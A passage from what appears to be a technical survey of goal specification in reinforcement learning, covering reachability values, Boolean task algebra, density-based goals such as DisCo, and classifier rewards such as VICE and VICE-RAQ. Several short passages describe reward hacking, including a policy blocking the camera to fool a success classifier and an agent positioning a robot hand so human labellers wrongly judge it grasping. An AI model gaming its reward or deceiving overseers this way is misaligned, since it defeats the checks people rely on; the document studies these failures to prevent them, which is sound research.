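A collision on the way to the goal makes this score positive whatever happens afterwards, and there are no weights to adjust. In a sum of rewards, by contrast, a large enough reward for arriving can outweigh the penalty for a collision, and So and colleagues note that practitioners end up adjusting the weights until the behaviour looks right.

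The equation is harder to solve by trial and error than the usual one, because applying it repeatedly doesn't necessarily bring an estimate closer to the answer. Hsu and colleagues fix this by blending in, with weight 1 − γ, the score the agent would get if the episode ended immediately. They prove that every state classified as good using the resulting value is good. This classification misses some good states, but fewer as γ approaches 1.

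Before learning methods, engineers solved such equations on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), a survey, puts the practical limit at six variables, far fewer than the cube task's 28. It lists learned versions with inputs of up to 112 numbers. However, a network only approximates the value, so the guarantee no longer holds automatically. Hsu and colleagues do not trust their trained policy and add a controller to supervise it.

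A correct value function can also leave the agent idle. In an example from So and colleagues, there are two states, 0 and 1, and the agent can move to either at any step but has to reach 1 eventually. Staying in 0 doesn't lower its score, because 1 will still be one step away. Both actions have the best possible value at every step, so an agent that always picks a best action may stay in 0 forever. Discounting removes the problem by making it worth less to reach 1 later. Instead of discounting, So and colleagues keep the original score and have the agent aim for the earliest time at which it can still get the best score.

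### Why combined values can be wrong

The minimum and maximum are exact for membership functions. If they were also exact for values, an agent that had learned to reach A and to reach B could handle "A and B" with no further training.

Taking the maximum of the value functions for A and B doesn't reliably show whether the agent can achieve "A and B". If max(V_A, V_B) is at most zero, the agent can reach either region from its current state, but it may be unable to reach both. Hsu and colleagues use the example of a particle that always drifts upward and can only steer sideways, with A on the left and B on the right at the same height. From well below, the particle can reach either one, but once it has reached A it can no longer get to B. If the particle could move freely, it could visit A and then B, but it still couldn't be in both at once because they don't overlap. In both cases, the maximum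 wrongly indicates that "A and B" is achievable.

Reaching and avoiding interact in the same way. Hsu and colleagues point out that in some states an agent can either reach a target or stay safe, but can't do both because the two aims need incompatible actions. In other states, the agent is certain to fail eventually but can reach the target safely first. For example, a robot whose battery is about to die can't avoid shutting down, but it may have time to place the cube.

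*Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves a general version of this: the intersection of the sets of states from which each of two tasks is possible can include states from which completing both is impossible. For "or", taking the union of the sets is exact when dynamics are deterministic, but not when outcomes are random.

The safe approach is to combine the membership functions first and then solve for the value of the result. If the cube should be in the tray and away from the mug, for example, the agent trains on max(l_tray, −l_mug), so there are no separate values to combine.

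If the task is to visit A and B at different times, no single region describes it, and the values have to refer to one another. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) gives an algorithm for visiting N targets in any order. For two targets, it first solves for V_A and V_B and then sets a new target, which with the signs used here is

$$\min\{\, \max(l_A, V_B), \; \max(l_B, V_A) \,\}$$

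This is at most zero when the agent is in A and can still reach B, or is in B and can still reach A. For the drifting particle, it is correctly positive everywhere. With more targets, the algorithm needs a value for every non-empty subset of them, or 7 values for three targets and 1,023 for ten. The method of So and colleagues has no rule for joining two arbitrary tasks with "and". Among the forms they can solve, a general "and" joins a task only to a condition on the current state.

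### The Boolean task algebra

Nangue Tasse and colleagues showed that combining values with logical operations can give exact results in their Boolean task algebra, where dynamics are deterministic and goals end the episode. Even in this setting, the operations fail on ordinary values, which reflect only the nearest goal.

Suppose, as in the grid of rooms that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof use, that each step gives a reward of −0.1 and that finishing at a goal gives 2 if the task accepts that goal and −0.1 if it doesn't. The agent is two steps from goal a, two steps from goal b and eight steps from goal c. Task 1 accepts a or c, and task 2 accepts b or c. Both tasks have an ordinary value of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, task 1 from going to a and task 2 from going to b, so neither value contains any information about c. The minimum of the two values is also 1.8, but only c satisfies both tasks, and going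 there has a value of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore learn an *extended* Q-function Q̄(s, g, a), which gives the value of action a when the agent is heading for goal g in particular. A heavy penalty for finishing at any other goal keeps the agent on course. The logical operations then apply to each goal separately:

$$\bar Q_{1 \text{ or } 2} = \max(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2) \qquad \bar Q_{1 \text{ and } 2} = \min(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2) \qquad \bar Q_{\text{not } 1} = \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_1$$

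Here Q̄_all belongs to the task that wants every goal and Q̄_none to the task that wants none. To act, the agent picks the action with the highest value over all goals. In the example, the best values work out as follows:

| Heading for | Task 1 | Task 2 | 1 and 2 | Not 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| b | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| c | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 |

For "1 and 2" the highest entry is 1.2, so the agent correctly goes to c. The method works because each row concerns a single final state, and two tasks that both end in c are satisfied at the same moment, so the problem of reaching A and B at different times can't arise.

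Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent in a four-room grid on only two tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. It could then immediately handle all 16 logical combinations of the two, including "one or the other but not both". In a video game where the agent sees only the screen, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could collect blue squares without more training. The researchers hope that writing tasks as readable logical expressions will make misspecified rewards less common.

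Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof apply the logical operations to the goal sets, then look up values. When training was short, this gave higher returns in the grid of rooms than combining learned values. They suspect that errors build up as one approximate value is fed into the next operation, and that "not" adds the most error because it uses three approximate values. When values are imperfect, it therefore seems better to combine the sets first, even where the algebra allows either order. In the video game, the two approaches ended up about equal.

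The assumptions exclude many problems. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds on the algebra, describes it as a tool for shortest-path problems. "Not 1" requires the agent to finish at some other goal, but not to avoid task 1's goals along the way. The agent also needs a value for every goal, which is practical for 16 rooms but not for the cube task, where each pose of the arm makes a new final state.

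One solution is to group the final states beforehand. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also experiment with Skill Machines, a later extension of the algebra that handles ordered tasks and defines a goal by which of several yes-or-no properties hold. In one test, a robot's state consisted of 60 numbers, but its three properties and one constraint made at most 16 combinations. The designer must still write a membership function for each property to decide whether it holds in a given state.

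### Goals written in logic

In some domains, the state itself consists of yes-or-no properties. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* studies planning problems in which a state is a set of *atoms*, facts such as ON(b1, b2), which means that block b1 is on block b2. A goal is also a set of atoms, and a state achieves the goal if it contains all of the goal's atoms. Any fact not in the goal can be true or false, so nuisance variables need no mask.

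A goal can also contain variables. The goal ON(X, Y) and ON(Y, Z), with X, Y and Z all different, describes any tower of three blocks. Projection plus tolerance can't express this goal, because no fixed group of coordinates has to match.

The paper compares three ways of choosing the new goal in hindsight relabelling. The first uses the complete final state, the second uses the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved, and the third uses an achieved structure that matches the original goal but has different objects, such as a tower of the wrong blocks. Of 1,500 test problems, most of them much larger than the training problems, the resulting agents solved 51.0%, 82.4% and 78.6% respectively. LAMA, a standard planning program, solved 80.8%.

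Relabelling with part of the original goal doesn't help when the goal has only one atom. In a maze where the goal was a single location, ten runs totalling 120 hours never produced a successful trajectory. Relabelling with different objects replaced the goal cell with one the agent had reached, and the agent learned to solve every test maze.

Training on partial goals can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In one domain, the agent makes sandwiches for a group of children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early, it can no longer feed everyone, much as the drifting particle can no longer reach B once it has gone to A. But it has fed some of the children, so relabelling records the episode as a success for that smaller goal, and the training data contain nothing about how to avoid the dead end.

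### When the state has no named variables

All these methods need a state whose parts have names. "Within 4 cm of the mark" requires a number for the cube's position, and ON(b1, b2) requires the blocks to have been identified already, but a robot's camera provides neither. Masking pixels doesn't solve this, because the cube appears in different pixels as it moves. Having a language model write the function doesn't either, because its code needs the same variables. The rewards in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' video game also depended on such variables, because they came from the game's own program, which stores every object's position.

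Vélez García and colleagues accept this objection. They deliberately kept to named variables to study the choice of goal set separately from perception. For camera images, they propose replacing the coordinates with learned features that a query can still switch on and off. They suggest, but did not test, latent factors (numbers inside a network that each track one aspect of the scene), object slots (a separate learned description of each object), keypoints (tracked points on an object) and descriptions of the state tied to language. With keypoints, the rule about the cube and the mark would be as easy to read as before, but it would give the right answer only when the tracker had found the cube.

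## Describing the goal set by a probability density

People who can't write down a rule for success can often still show examples of it. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, fit a probability density to a few dozen states in which a task is done, and reward the agent for being where that density is high. DisCo is short for "distribution-conditioned": a single policy learns many tasks, and its extra input is the list of numbers ω that defines the density, where a goal-conditioned policy would take a goal state. The policy maximises

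$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log p_g(s_t; \omega)\right]$$

Conkey and Hermans (2020) argued in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* for using probability densities as goals in robot planning, because densities can represent the usual kinds of goal. A single goal state is a density with all its probability at one point, and a goal set is a uniform density over a region. A density can also represent uncertainty about where the goal is, for example when a robot has to intercept a moving target.

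### Relations between objects

Suppose a robot has to put an item in a box, and the box can be anywhere along a table. Let x₁ be the item's position and x₂ the box's. The reward −(x₁ − x₂)²/2 depends only on the gap between them. For comparison, the last column scores the same states by half the squared distance to one goal state, (2, 2):

| Item, box | Result | Relation reward | Goal-state reward |
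|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | item at the box | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 7 | item at the box | 0 | −25 |
| 2, 7 | item 5 units away | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The goal-state reward is higher for the failure than for one of the successes. Ignoring some of the variables doesn't help, because a query like those Vélez García and colleagues use can only specify a fixed place for the item or leave it out.

A Gaussian density can express the relation through its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. With mean μ, and without the terms that don't depend on the state, its log-density is

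$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

Say that the box's position has a variance of 100 and the item's position differs from it by an error with a variance of 1. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100 \\ 100 & 100 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the mean at (5, 5), the three states score −0.045, −0.02 and −12.52, almost the same as under the relation reward. A programmer could write this rule in one line, but the Gaussian can learn it from examples in which the box's position varies and the item is always in the box.

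### Whether a density can express any reward

Nasiriany and colleagues make the much broader claim that a goal density can represent any reward function of the state. Given a reward r, they set p(s) proportional to exp(r(s)). Then log p(s) = r(s) − log Z, where Z is the integral of exp(r) over all states, so the same policy maximises both r and log p. If the reward also depends on the action, they add the previous action to the state. *Active inference* (2019) draws the same connection for active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent's goals are a probability distribution over what it prefers to observe.

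The argument holds only if Z is finite. On an endless table, the integral for the relation reward above diverges because exp(r) stays at 1 all along the line x₁ = x₂. Giving the table edges makes Z finite, and so does a Gaussian like the one above, which adds a very slight preference for the middle.

A uniform density over the goal set causes more trouble, because it is zero outside the set and its logarithm there is minus infinity. An agent nearly always starts outside the set, so if the log density is summed over all visited states, every policy totals minus infinity and the policies can't be ranked. Conkey and Hermans score only the final state, but the objective they minimise is still infinite for any plan that ends outside the set, and it has no gradient there to guide an optimiser. For such goals they reverse the comparison and measure how well the plan's predicted end states cover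 the goal region.

The indicator reward avoids the infinity, but it corresponds to a strange density, only about 2.7 times as high inside the goal set as outside, since exp(1) is about 2.7 and exp(0) is 1. If the set takes up 1% of the workspace, 97% of the probability lies outside it. Multiplying the reward by 10 puts 99.6% of the probability inside, although the best policies stay the same. The claim is algebraically correct for bounded state spaces and finite rewards, but the resulting density may reveal little about which states are goals.

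The constant log Z doesn't affect which policy is best if every episode has the same length, because it subtracts the same total from every policy's return. It can change the best policy if the agent can end an episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward learning, includes a three-state problem in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or leave for good. The agent should stay if every step earns +1 but leave at once if every step earns −1, even though the two rewards differ only by a constant.

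When the reward is a log-density, a change of units can flip its sign. For example, a Gaussian over one coordinate of a cube's position, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, has a peak log-density of about −0.9 if the coordinate is in centimetres and +3.7 if it is in metres. An agent that can quit, and gets zero reward afterwards, would quit even at the exact centre of the goal with centimetres, but would stay there with metres.

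Dropping the constant, as Nasiriany and colleagues do for the Gaussian, makes the reward zero or negative everywhere. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that always-negative rewards push agents to end episodes as soon as possible. Pong's dissertation, *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse* (2021), gives a training horizon of 100 steps for DisCo. This avoids the problem as long as nothing ends an episode sooner.

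If an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the designer has to specify the value of the time after it ends, which a handful of example states doesn't determine. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) learns a reward for that time from demonstrations. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) sets its value to zero, but notes that people may value it differently if finishing frees the agent for other work.

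### Three families of densities

Once the designer fixes a family of densities, the policy can be asked only for the rewards in that family. Nasiriany and colleagues tried three:

- A single Gaussian can express a target, a tolerance for each variable and linear relations between variables. For a state of 28 numbers, like that of the OGBench cube task, it needs 434 parameters: 28 means and 406 distinct entries of the covariance matrix.
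- A mixture of four Gaussians can express "in any of these four places". It would need 1,739 parameters for the same state.
- For images, they first train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of features and reconstructs the image from it. The goal is then a Gaussian over the features. Pong used 64 features for images of 48 by 48 pixels, so the goal takes 128 numbers, a mean and a variance for each feature.

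A larger family of densities covers more tasks, but identifying one member takes more examples, and the policy has to learn what to do for many more inputs. The autoencoder keeps the list of parameters short, but its Gaussian has no covariances, so it can express "item at the box" only if the learned features capture something like the gap between the item and the box. People also can't tell what the goal is by looking at the 128 numbers.

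### Fitting the density to examples

The user supplies K states in which the task is done, and *maximum likelihood* picks the parameters that make those states most probable:

$$\omega^* = \arg\max_\omega \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_g(s_k; \omega)$$

A Gaussian fitted to the goal examples has their mean and covariance. For images, the encoder maps each of the K examples to a small Gaussian over the features, and the goal is the single Gaussian with the same mean and variances as those K Gaussians pooled.

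Nasiriany and colleagues used only 30 to 50 examples per task, and so few are bound to contain chance correlations. Pong describes how they cleaned up the Gaussian:

1. Add a little random noise to the examples, then compute μ and Σ.
2. Add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, if necessary, so that the variance in its widest direction is at most 100 times the variance in its narrowest.
3. Invert Σ and divide by the largest entry in absolute value.
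4. Set every entry smaller than 0.25 in absolute value to zero.

The last step determines which variables are nuisance variables. For uncorrelated variables, the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are one over the variances, so a variable drops out of the reward if its standard deviation after step 2 is more than twice the smallest one. The examples therefore have to vary widely in everything that doesn't matter to the goal, such as how far the gripper is open.

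Cutting entries one by one can also produce a matrix that doesn't belong to any Gaussian. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the first variable is one unit above its mean, the reward now rises without limit as the second variable falls. A bounded workspace caps the reward, but the agent would still move toward the edge.

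### Subtasks from a conditional Gaussian

A robot that has to arrange four blocks can place them one at a time, but the right place for the red block depends on the final arrangement. To avoid collecting new examples for every arrangement, Nasiriany and colleagues gather pairs (s, s_f), where s_f is a final arrangement and s is a state in which the red block is already where s_f requires it. They fit one Gaussian to the pairs. For a new s_f, the standard formulas for a conditional Gaussian then give the density for the subtask:

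$$\bar\mu = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(s_f - \mu_2) \qquad \bar\Sigma = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$$

The subscript 1 refers to s and 2 to s_f. Suppose the red block's final position has a mean of 5 and a variance of 9, and in the examples the block's position differs from its final position by an error with variance 0.01. If the new arrangement puts the block at 3, the conditional mean is 5 + (9/9)(3 − 5) = 3 and the variance is 9.01 − 9 = 0.01. A blue block whose position varied freely in the examples keeps its full variance of 9, and the clean-up then removes it from the reward. The reward therefore depends on how close the red block is to 3 and not on where the blue block is, without anyone having to write that rule.

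The formulas can express only subtasks whose target moves in proportion to s_f and whose tolerances never change, which rules out a subtask such as "put the block on whichever side is free."

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) gave agents in a grid world different preference distributions, with and without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions affect the world.

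### Relabelling a distribution

Hindsight relabelling can still be used if the algorithm replaces the covariance as well as the mean. For a recorded step, the algorithm sets the new mean to a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory, draws a covariance at random from those in the stored data, and recomputes the reward.

If the covariance for "item at the box" is used and the agent ended at (2, 7), the relabelled goal is roughly "item 5 units to the left of the box". The failed attempt becomes a demonstration of this different relation, useful wherever the box is. Relabelling with the state (2, 7) alone would teach the agent only about that one arrangement.

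### Experiments

Nasiriany and colleagues tested DisCo in simulation with five random seeds. They used a flat world with four movable objects, a Sawyer robot arm with four blocks and a tray, and a furniture kit with three shelves and a pole. In the first experiments, each family of densities had its own task. For the Gaussian, the agent had to get a red block into the tray and ignore the other blocks. For the mixture, it had to bring an object to any of four places. For the image version, it had to move the robot's hand to a fixed position despite visual distractions.

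The published learning curves show the final distance to the target, scaled so that a value of 1 means doing no better than a random policy. DisCo often matched an agent trained on the true reward and consistently beat VICE, which trains a classifier on the same examples. VICE often failed to learn. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that it needed more data, since its developers had used hundreds or thousands of examples. The result therefore favours densities when examples are scarce, but doesn't show which method is better when they are plentiful.

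The second set of experiments used conditional Gaussians to split longer tasks into subtasks and gave each subtask equal time. The agent had to bring each object close to its final position (within 1 unit in the flat world, which is 8 units wide, and within 0.10 units for the Sawyer arm) or attach the shelves to the pole. The agent had not seen the evaluation arrangements before. DisCo completed significantly more of the subtasks than VICE, although VICE trained a separate policy for each one and so collected several times as much data. Relabelling sped up learning, and relabelling the mean mattered most.

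DisCo also beat a goal-conditioned agent with hindsight relabelling, but that comparison is less informative. DisCo had examples of every subtask, which the other agent didn't. The goal-conditioned agent was also rewarded by its distance from the full goal state, the kind of reward with which Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved none of their tasks. Pong found that the agent quickly learned to put the hand where the goal state had it and neglected the blocks. This shows how nuisance variables can undermine a distance reward, but an agent with a hand-written goal set would have been a stronger baseline.

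### High density and success

A log-density reward is highest at the densest state, however wide the density is. Conkey and Hermans show the effect of this with a rolling ball and a patch of ground that makes its path less predictable. When they maximised the expected log-density of the ball's final position, the planned path avoided the patch and the ball ended close to the mean. When they matched the whole goal density, the planned path went near the patch so that the added noise would reproduce the density's spread.

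For a goal set, ending near the mean is usually fine, because the agent only needs to reach one good state. Some tasks, though, require the agent to spread its visits out. *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) trains a policy so that the states it visits match the goal distribution, and *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for varied visits across the whole goal set. But trying to cover a density can also make the agent miss the goal. When Conkey and Hermans used a mixture of two separate targets, they got a path that ended between the two.

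A deeper difficulty is that density depends on how the state is described, as *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out. Suppose the examples show a drawer open by anything up to 10 cm, with all openings equally common, so the density of the opening is flat. If the state contains the square of the opening instead, the density at 1 cm is nine times the density at 9 cm, and the agent gets more reward for nearly closing the drawer. The rule "open by at most 10 cm" picks out the same states either way.

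The problem is harder to spot in images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images that image generators assign the highest density and found blurry images and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. An agent rewarded for the density of its camera image might therefore get a high reward by pointing its camera at something bland. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a model trained on expert videos to score each frame by its probability given the preceding frames. This rewards the agent for moving like the expert, which is narrower than rewarding it for reaching the goal set.

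*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) compares the density of states and actions in successful episodes with their density in failed ones. It adds the logarithm of the ratio of these densities to the ordinary reward for success. Recording the drawer's opening as its square multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. A state that is equally common in successes and failures, such as one with an open gripper, gets no extra reward. The logarithm can still be minus infinity where there is no data, and estimating the ratio requires examples of both success and failure, as training a classifier does.

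## Training a classifier on examples of success

Classifying states as successes is easier than fitting a density to the successful ones. The classifier only has to learn what separates successes from other states, whereas the density has to model everything in the successful states, including the lighting and the angle of the gripper.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, argue for using a classifier because users can often recognise a successful outcome when they would struggle to write a program that checks for it, especially from camera images. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, compare the approach to building a car detector, where the training pictures define what counts as a car. The user doesn't need to know how the robot could do the task. To give a one-armed robot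 examples of an open door, she can open one with both hands or search the internet for pictures.

The examples are only training data, and the goal set is the region that the trained classifier accepts. If the user supplies 80 photographs of a mug on a coaster, the classifier will also accept or reject a mug that overhangs the edge by a centimetre.

### What the classifier learns

A classifier needs negative examples as well as positive ones, and a convenient source is the agent's own experience. Let p_E(s) be the density of state s among the user's examples and p_π(s) its density among the states that the policy visits. Training draws equally many states from each source and rewards the classifier for giving examples a high output D(s) and visited states a low one. The average contribution of state s to this objective is

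$$\tfrac12\, p_E(s)\log D(s) + \tfrac12\, p_\pi(s)\log\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), and therefore

$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_\pi(s)}$$

A state that is four times as common among the examples as among the visited states scores 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If training then leads the policy to visit that state four times as often, its score drops to 0.5, and another fourfold increase lowers it to 0.2, although the state itself hasn't changed. The score measures how typical a state is of the examples compared with the policy's current behaviour, not the probability that the task is achieved. It also depends on the mix of training data. With five visited states for every example instead of one, the state that scored 0.8 would score 4/9, or about 0.44.

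If a person has instead checked that every negative is a failure, no state belongs to both groups (unless the images are ambiguous), so the formula gives 1 for successes and 0 for failures, however common each state is. For a state in neither group, the formula gives 0/0, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. A policy trained to maximize reward can end up in such states.

### How a policy fools a fixed classifier

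The simplest method is to train the classifier once, on labelled successes and failures, and then keep it fixed. The agent's reward is log D(s), the logarithm of the predicted probability of success. Singh and colleagues note that this reward often rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, so it can guide an agent that would almost never earn an indicator reward by chance.

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and the negatives show the mug all over the table but always in full view. If the arm blocks the camera, the image resembles neither the successes nor the negatives, and the classifier might give it a score of 0.95. Blocking the camera once by accident is then enough for the agent to start learning to do it. According to Singh and colleagues, the user can prevent such exploitation only by supplying negatives that cover the whole state space. In their tests on a real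 robot, policies trained with a fixed classifier had a 0% success rate on all three tasks.

Fixed classifiers sometimes work. In *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering* (2021), Balakuntala, Kaur and colleagues used one to teach a robot arm to peel, write and clean. Their software picked training frames from videos of people doing each task. The positive examples were moments when a hand started or stopped touching an object, except for the first such moment, which marked the start of the skill. The negative examples came from the first 30% of each video, on the assumption that nobody had finished by then. The reward was the classifier's output minus 1 when that output was below a threshold, and 1 when it was above. The robot succeeded 100% of the time at peeling and writing and 80% of the time at cleaning.

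The policy in that system probably had less opportunity to earn reward without succeeding at the task. Its input was four yes-or-no values, such as whether the hand was touching something and whether the arm blocked the camera. The demonstrations also determined which directions the robot controlled by position and which by force.

### Using visited states as negatives

VICE, the classifier method that DisCo outperformed with 30 to 50 examples per task, keeps training the classifier while the agent learns. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. It repeats three steps:

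1. Run the current policy and record what it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the user's examples from the visited states.
3. Improve the policy, using the learned score as its reward.

If the policy learns to block the camera, the next round's negatives will contain many images of a blocked camera, and the classifier will score those images lower. The user doesn't have to predict this behavior or supply any negatives.

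The classifier in VICE has a special form that takes into account the policy's probability π(a | s) of choosing each action:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The network learns f, which also serves as the reward. Fu and colleagues show that f becomes the log-probability of success once the process has converged. Before that, it still depends on where the policy goes. If π_E(a | s) is the probability of action a among the examples, setting D equal to its optimum and solving for f gives

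$$\exp f(s,a) = \pi_E(a \mid s)\,\frac{p_E(s)}{p_\pi(s)}$$

The policy's action probabilities have cancelled out, but p_π(s) remains, so the reward for a state still falls as the policy visits it more often.

The user can also choose whether VICE trains the agent to succeed at every time step, which means staying in the goal set, or at least once, which means reaching it. Fu and colleagues supplied between 500 and 10,000 success states per task. In simulation, VICE brought the agent closer to its goals than a classifier trained in advance on balanced classes.

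### When successes count as failures

One objection to VICE is that it labels everything the policy does as a failure, even when the policy succeeds. Suppose a robot has to put a book into either of two free slots on a shelf, and the user's examples are split evenly between them. If we count only final states, a policy that always uses the left slot lowers that slot's score to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3. The right slot's score is 1, since the policy never goes there. The robot therefore gets more reward for using the right slot, although both are equally good, until it uses each slot half the time and both score 0.5.

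This does limited harm if the examples are varied. A failure that never appears among the examples scores 0, so placing the book in either slot still scores higher than dropping it. A third free slot that appears in none of the examples is a bigger problem. Once the policy has visited it, the ideal classifier scores it 0, the same as a dropped book. A real network might generalise from the other two slots, but its training data include the third slot only as a negative example. With few examples, the network can also memorise individual photographs and reject everything else. Singh and colleagues cite this overfitting as the reason VICE needs so many examples.

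Drawing the negatives from everything the agent has done so far, instead of only its latest behaviour, helps somewhat. If successes make up 10% of the stored states and are distributed like the examples, the classifier gives them a score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The score falls toward 0.5 as successes make up more of the stored states.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* deals with the objection more directly by treating visited states as a mixture of successes and failures. If a fraction α of them are successes, distributed like the examples, then p_π = α p_E + (1 − α) p_F, where p_F is the density of failures. If α is known, one can subtract the successes' contribution and train the classifier against p_F alone. But α is usually unknown, and it grows as the policy improves.

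### Asking a person about selected states

Singh and colleagues' remedy is a system that, at fixed intervals, shows the user one image from the robot's recent experience and asks whether the task is done. If she answers yes, the system adds the image to the examples of success. When they combined these queries with VICE, the system could ignore a "no", because VICE already treats every visited state as a negative.

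They asked about the unlabelled state with the highest predicted probability of success. A common alternative is to ask about the state where the classifier is least certain, but they found that this didn't work very well. A policy exploits a classifier through false positives, which by definition have high scores, so asking about uncertain states tends to miss them. Asking about the highest-scoring states also finds real successes that the examples missed, such as the book in the third slot.

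They also needed a smoother reward, because a neural network's output can switch abruptly from "failure" to "success". So they trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image is labeled 0.7.

The methods were compared in simulation on three tasks, pushing a mug, opening a cabinet door and picking up a ball, with ten example images per task and five random seeds. The combined method, VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries"), did best or tied for best on every task. On the door task it succeeded nearly every time, while agents trained on the true all-or-nothing reward failed for all seeds but one. A learned reward that gives credit for getting closer to the goal can therefore be easier to learn from than a correct reward that doesn't.

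The real robot received only 84-by-84-pixel images. The last four columns give success rates in per cent over ten trials. "Queries only" adds the user's answers to an ordinary classifier without using other visited states as negatives.

| Task | Examples | Queries | Training time | VICE-RAQ | Queries only | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 80 | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
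| Drape a cloth over a box | 80 | 50 | 4 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 80 | 75 | 3 hours | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. With either queries or visited negatives alone, the robot solved some of the tasks, but it needed both to solve all three. The gap between VICE-RAQ and the fixed classifier is far too large to be luck, though ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A robot that succeeds three times in four has about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

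In the book task, the robot usually chose the slot nearest its starting position, whereas a single goal image would have sent it to the same slot every time. The starting positions were random, so the robot kept using both slots and neither slot's score collapsed.

Asking a person for labels can fail if the person judges wrongly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. More labels from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior, but a second camera would have shown that the hand was not holding the object.

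### Learning the value directly from examples

Eysenbach and colleagues leave out the reward altogether. Their method, *recursive classification of examples*, trains a network C(s, a) to predict whether the agent will succeed in the future if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The network's output is set up so that

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = \text{discounted probability of future success}$$

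If every state either solves the task or doesn't, this is the successor measure of the goal set, scaled by 1 − γ.

Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a success example s\* and let the current policy choose an action a\* for it. Train C(s\*, a\*) toward 1, with weight 1 − γ.
2. Draw a recorded step from s to s′ under action a, and let the policy choose an action a′ for s′.
3. Compute w = C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′)), the current estimate of future success from the next state.
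4. Train C(s, a) toward γw/(1 + γw), with weight 1 + γw.
5. Adjust the policy toward actions with a higher C.

If γ = 0.98 and C(s′, a′) is 1/3, then w is 0.5 and the target for C(s, a) is 0.49/1.49, or about 0.33. If success were impossible from the next state, w and the target would both be 0. VICE would treat both steps as negatives, but in this method a step's target depends on the state it leads to. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method converges when there are finitely many states and the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action.

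How often the agent visits a state still matters, however. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state solves the task is

$$P(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_U(s)}\, P_U(\text{success})$$

where p_U(s) is how often the user visited the state while collecting examples, and P_U(success) is how often she succeeded overall. The examples don't reveal p_U, so the method substitutes the frequencies in the agent's own data. Eysenbach and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A person who tidies a room may put most things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly deals with shelves near the floor. The high shelf is common among the examples and rare in the robot's data, so the method rates it as more satisfactory, although it may be much harder for the robot to reach.

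They tested the method on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each, and reported total reward during training instead of success rates. The method did better on every task than all the alternatives, which included VICE and two positive-unlabelled methods, ORIL and PURL. It learned to pick an object from a bin and to hammer in a nail, tasks on which none of the others made any progress.

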